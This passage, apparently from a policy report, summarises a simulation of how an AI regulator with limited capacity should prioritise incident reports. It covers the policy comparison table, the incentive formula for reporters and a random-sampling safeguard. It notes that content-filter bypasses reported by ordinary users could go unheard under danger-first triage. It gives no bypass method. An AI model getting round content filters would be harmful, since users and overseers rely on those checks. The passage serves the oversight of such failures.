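Even a well-designed trigger may produce more reports than a regulator can handle. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) simulated an authority that could process only half its average workload. Each month it received about 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and five from experts. The researchers compared four policies for choosing which reports to process: in order of arrival, at random, most dangerous first, or by balancing danger against variety. They ran each policy 100 times over 15 simulated months.

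| Policy | Average potential damage per report | Average cost per report | Damage addressed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Most dangerous first | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Danger and variety | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that choosing by danger more than doubles the damage an authority can address with the same resources. Balancing danger against variety addresses only about 5% less damage with those resources than putting the most dangerous first.

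The choice also affects who reports in future. Cebrian and colleagues assume that people lose interest when the authority ignores their reports:

next month's incentive = this month's incentive × [1 + γ(π − β)]

Here π is the share of a group's reports that the authority processes, β is the share the group expects, and γ is how strongly the group reacts. The simulation keeps the incentive between 0.5 and 1.5. If, for illustration, users expect the authority to process half their reports but it processes only a fifth, and γ is 0.2, their incentive falls by 6% a month and reaches the minimum within a year. In the simulation, experts reported more and users reported less. Security risks declined because the authority dealt with them, while problems with content moderation returned.

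That last result matters for bypasses because only ordinary users report content moderation problems in the simulation. An authority that mostly reads expert reports could therefore stop hearing about content filter failures even as they become more common.

The simulation can't show how likely this is. Cebrian and colleagues assumed that expert reports tend to involve much greater damage, so a danger-first policy was bound to favour them. When they applied the method to about 152,000 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic material, the danger-first policy again dealt with the most harmful cases earlier. But those conversations don't show whether people stop reporting when an authority ignores them.

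Guarding against the risk still takes little effort. A regulator could spend most of its time on the most serious reports and, say, a tenth on a random selection of the rest. It could also tell everyone who files a report what happened to it. If the random selection repeatedly included the same kind of image from the same service, the regulator could ask the company to run its held-out test again.
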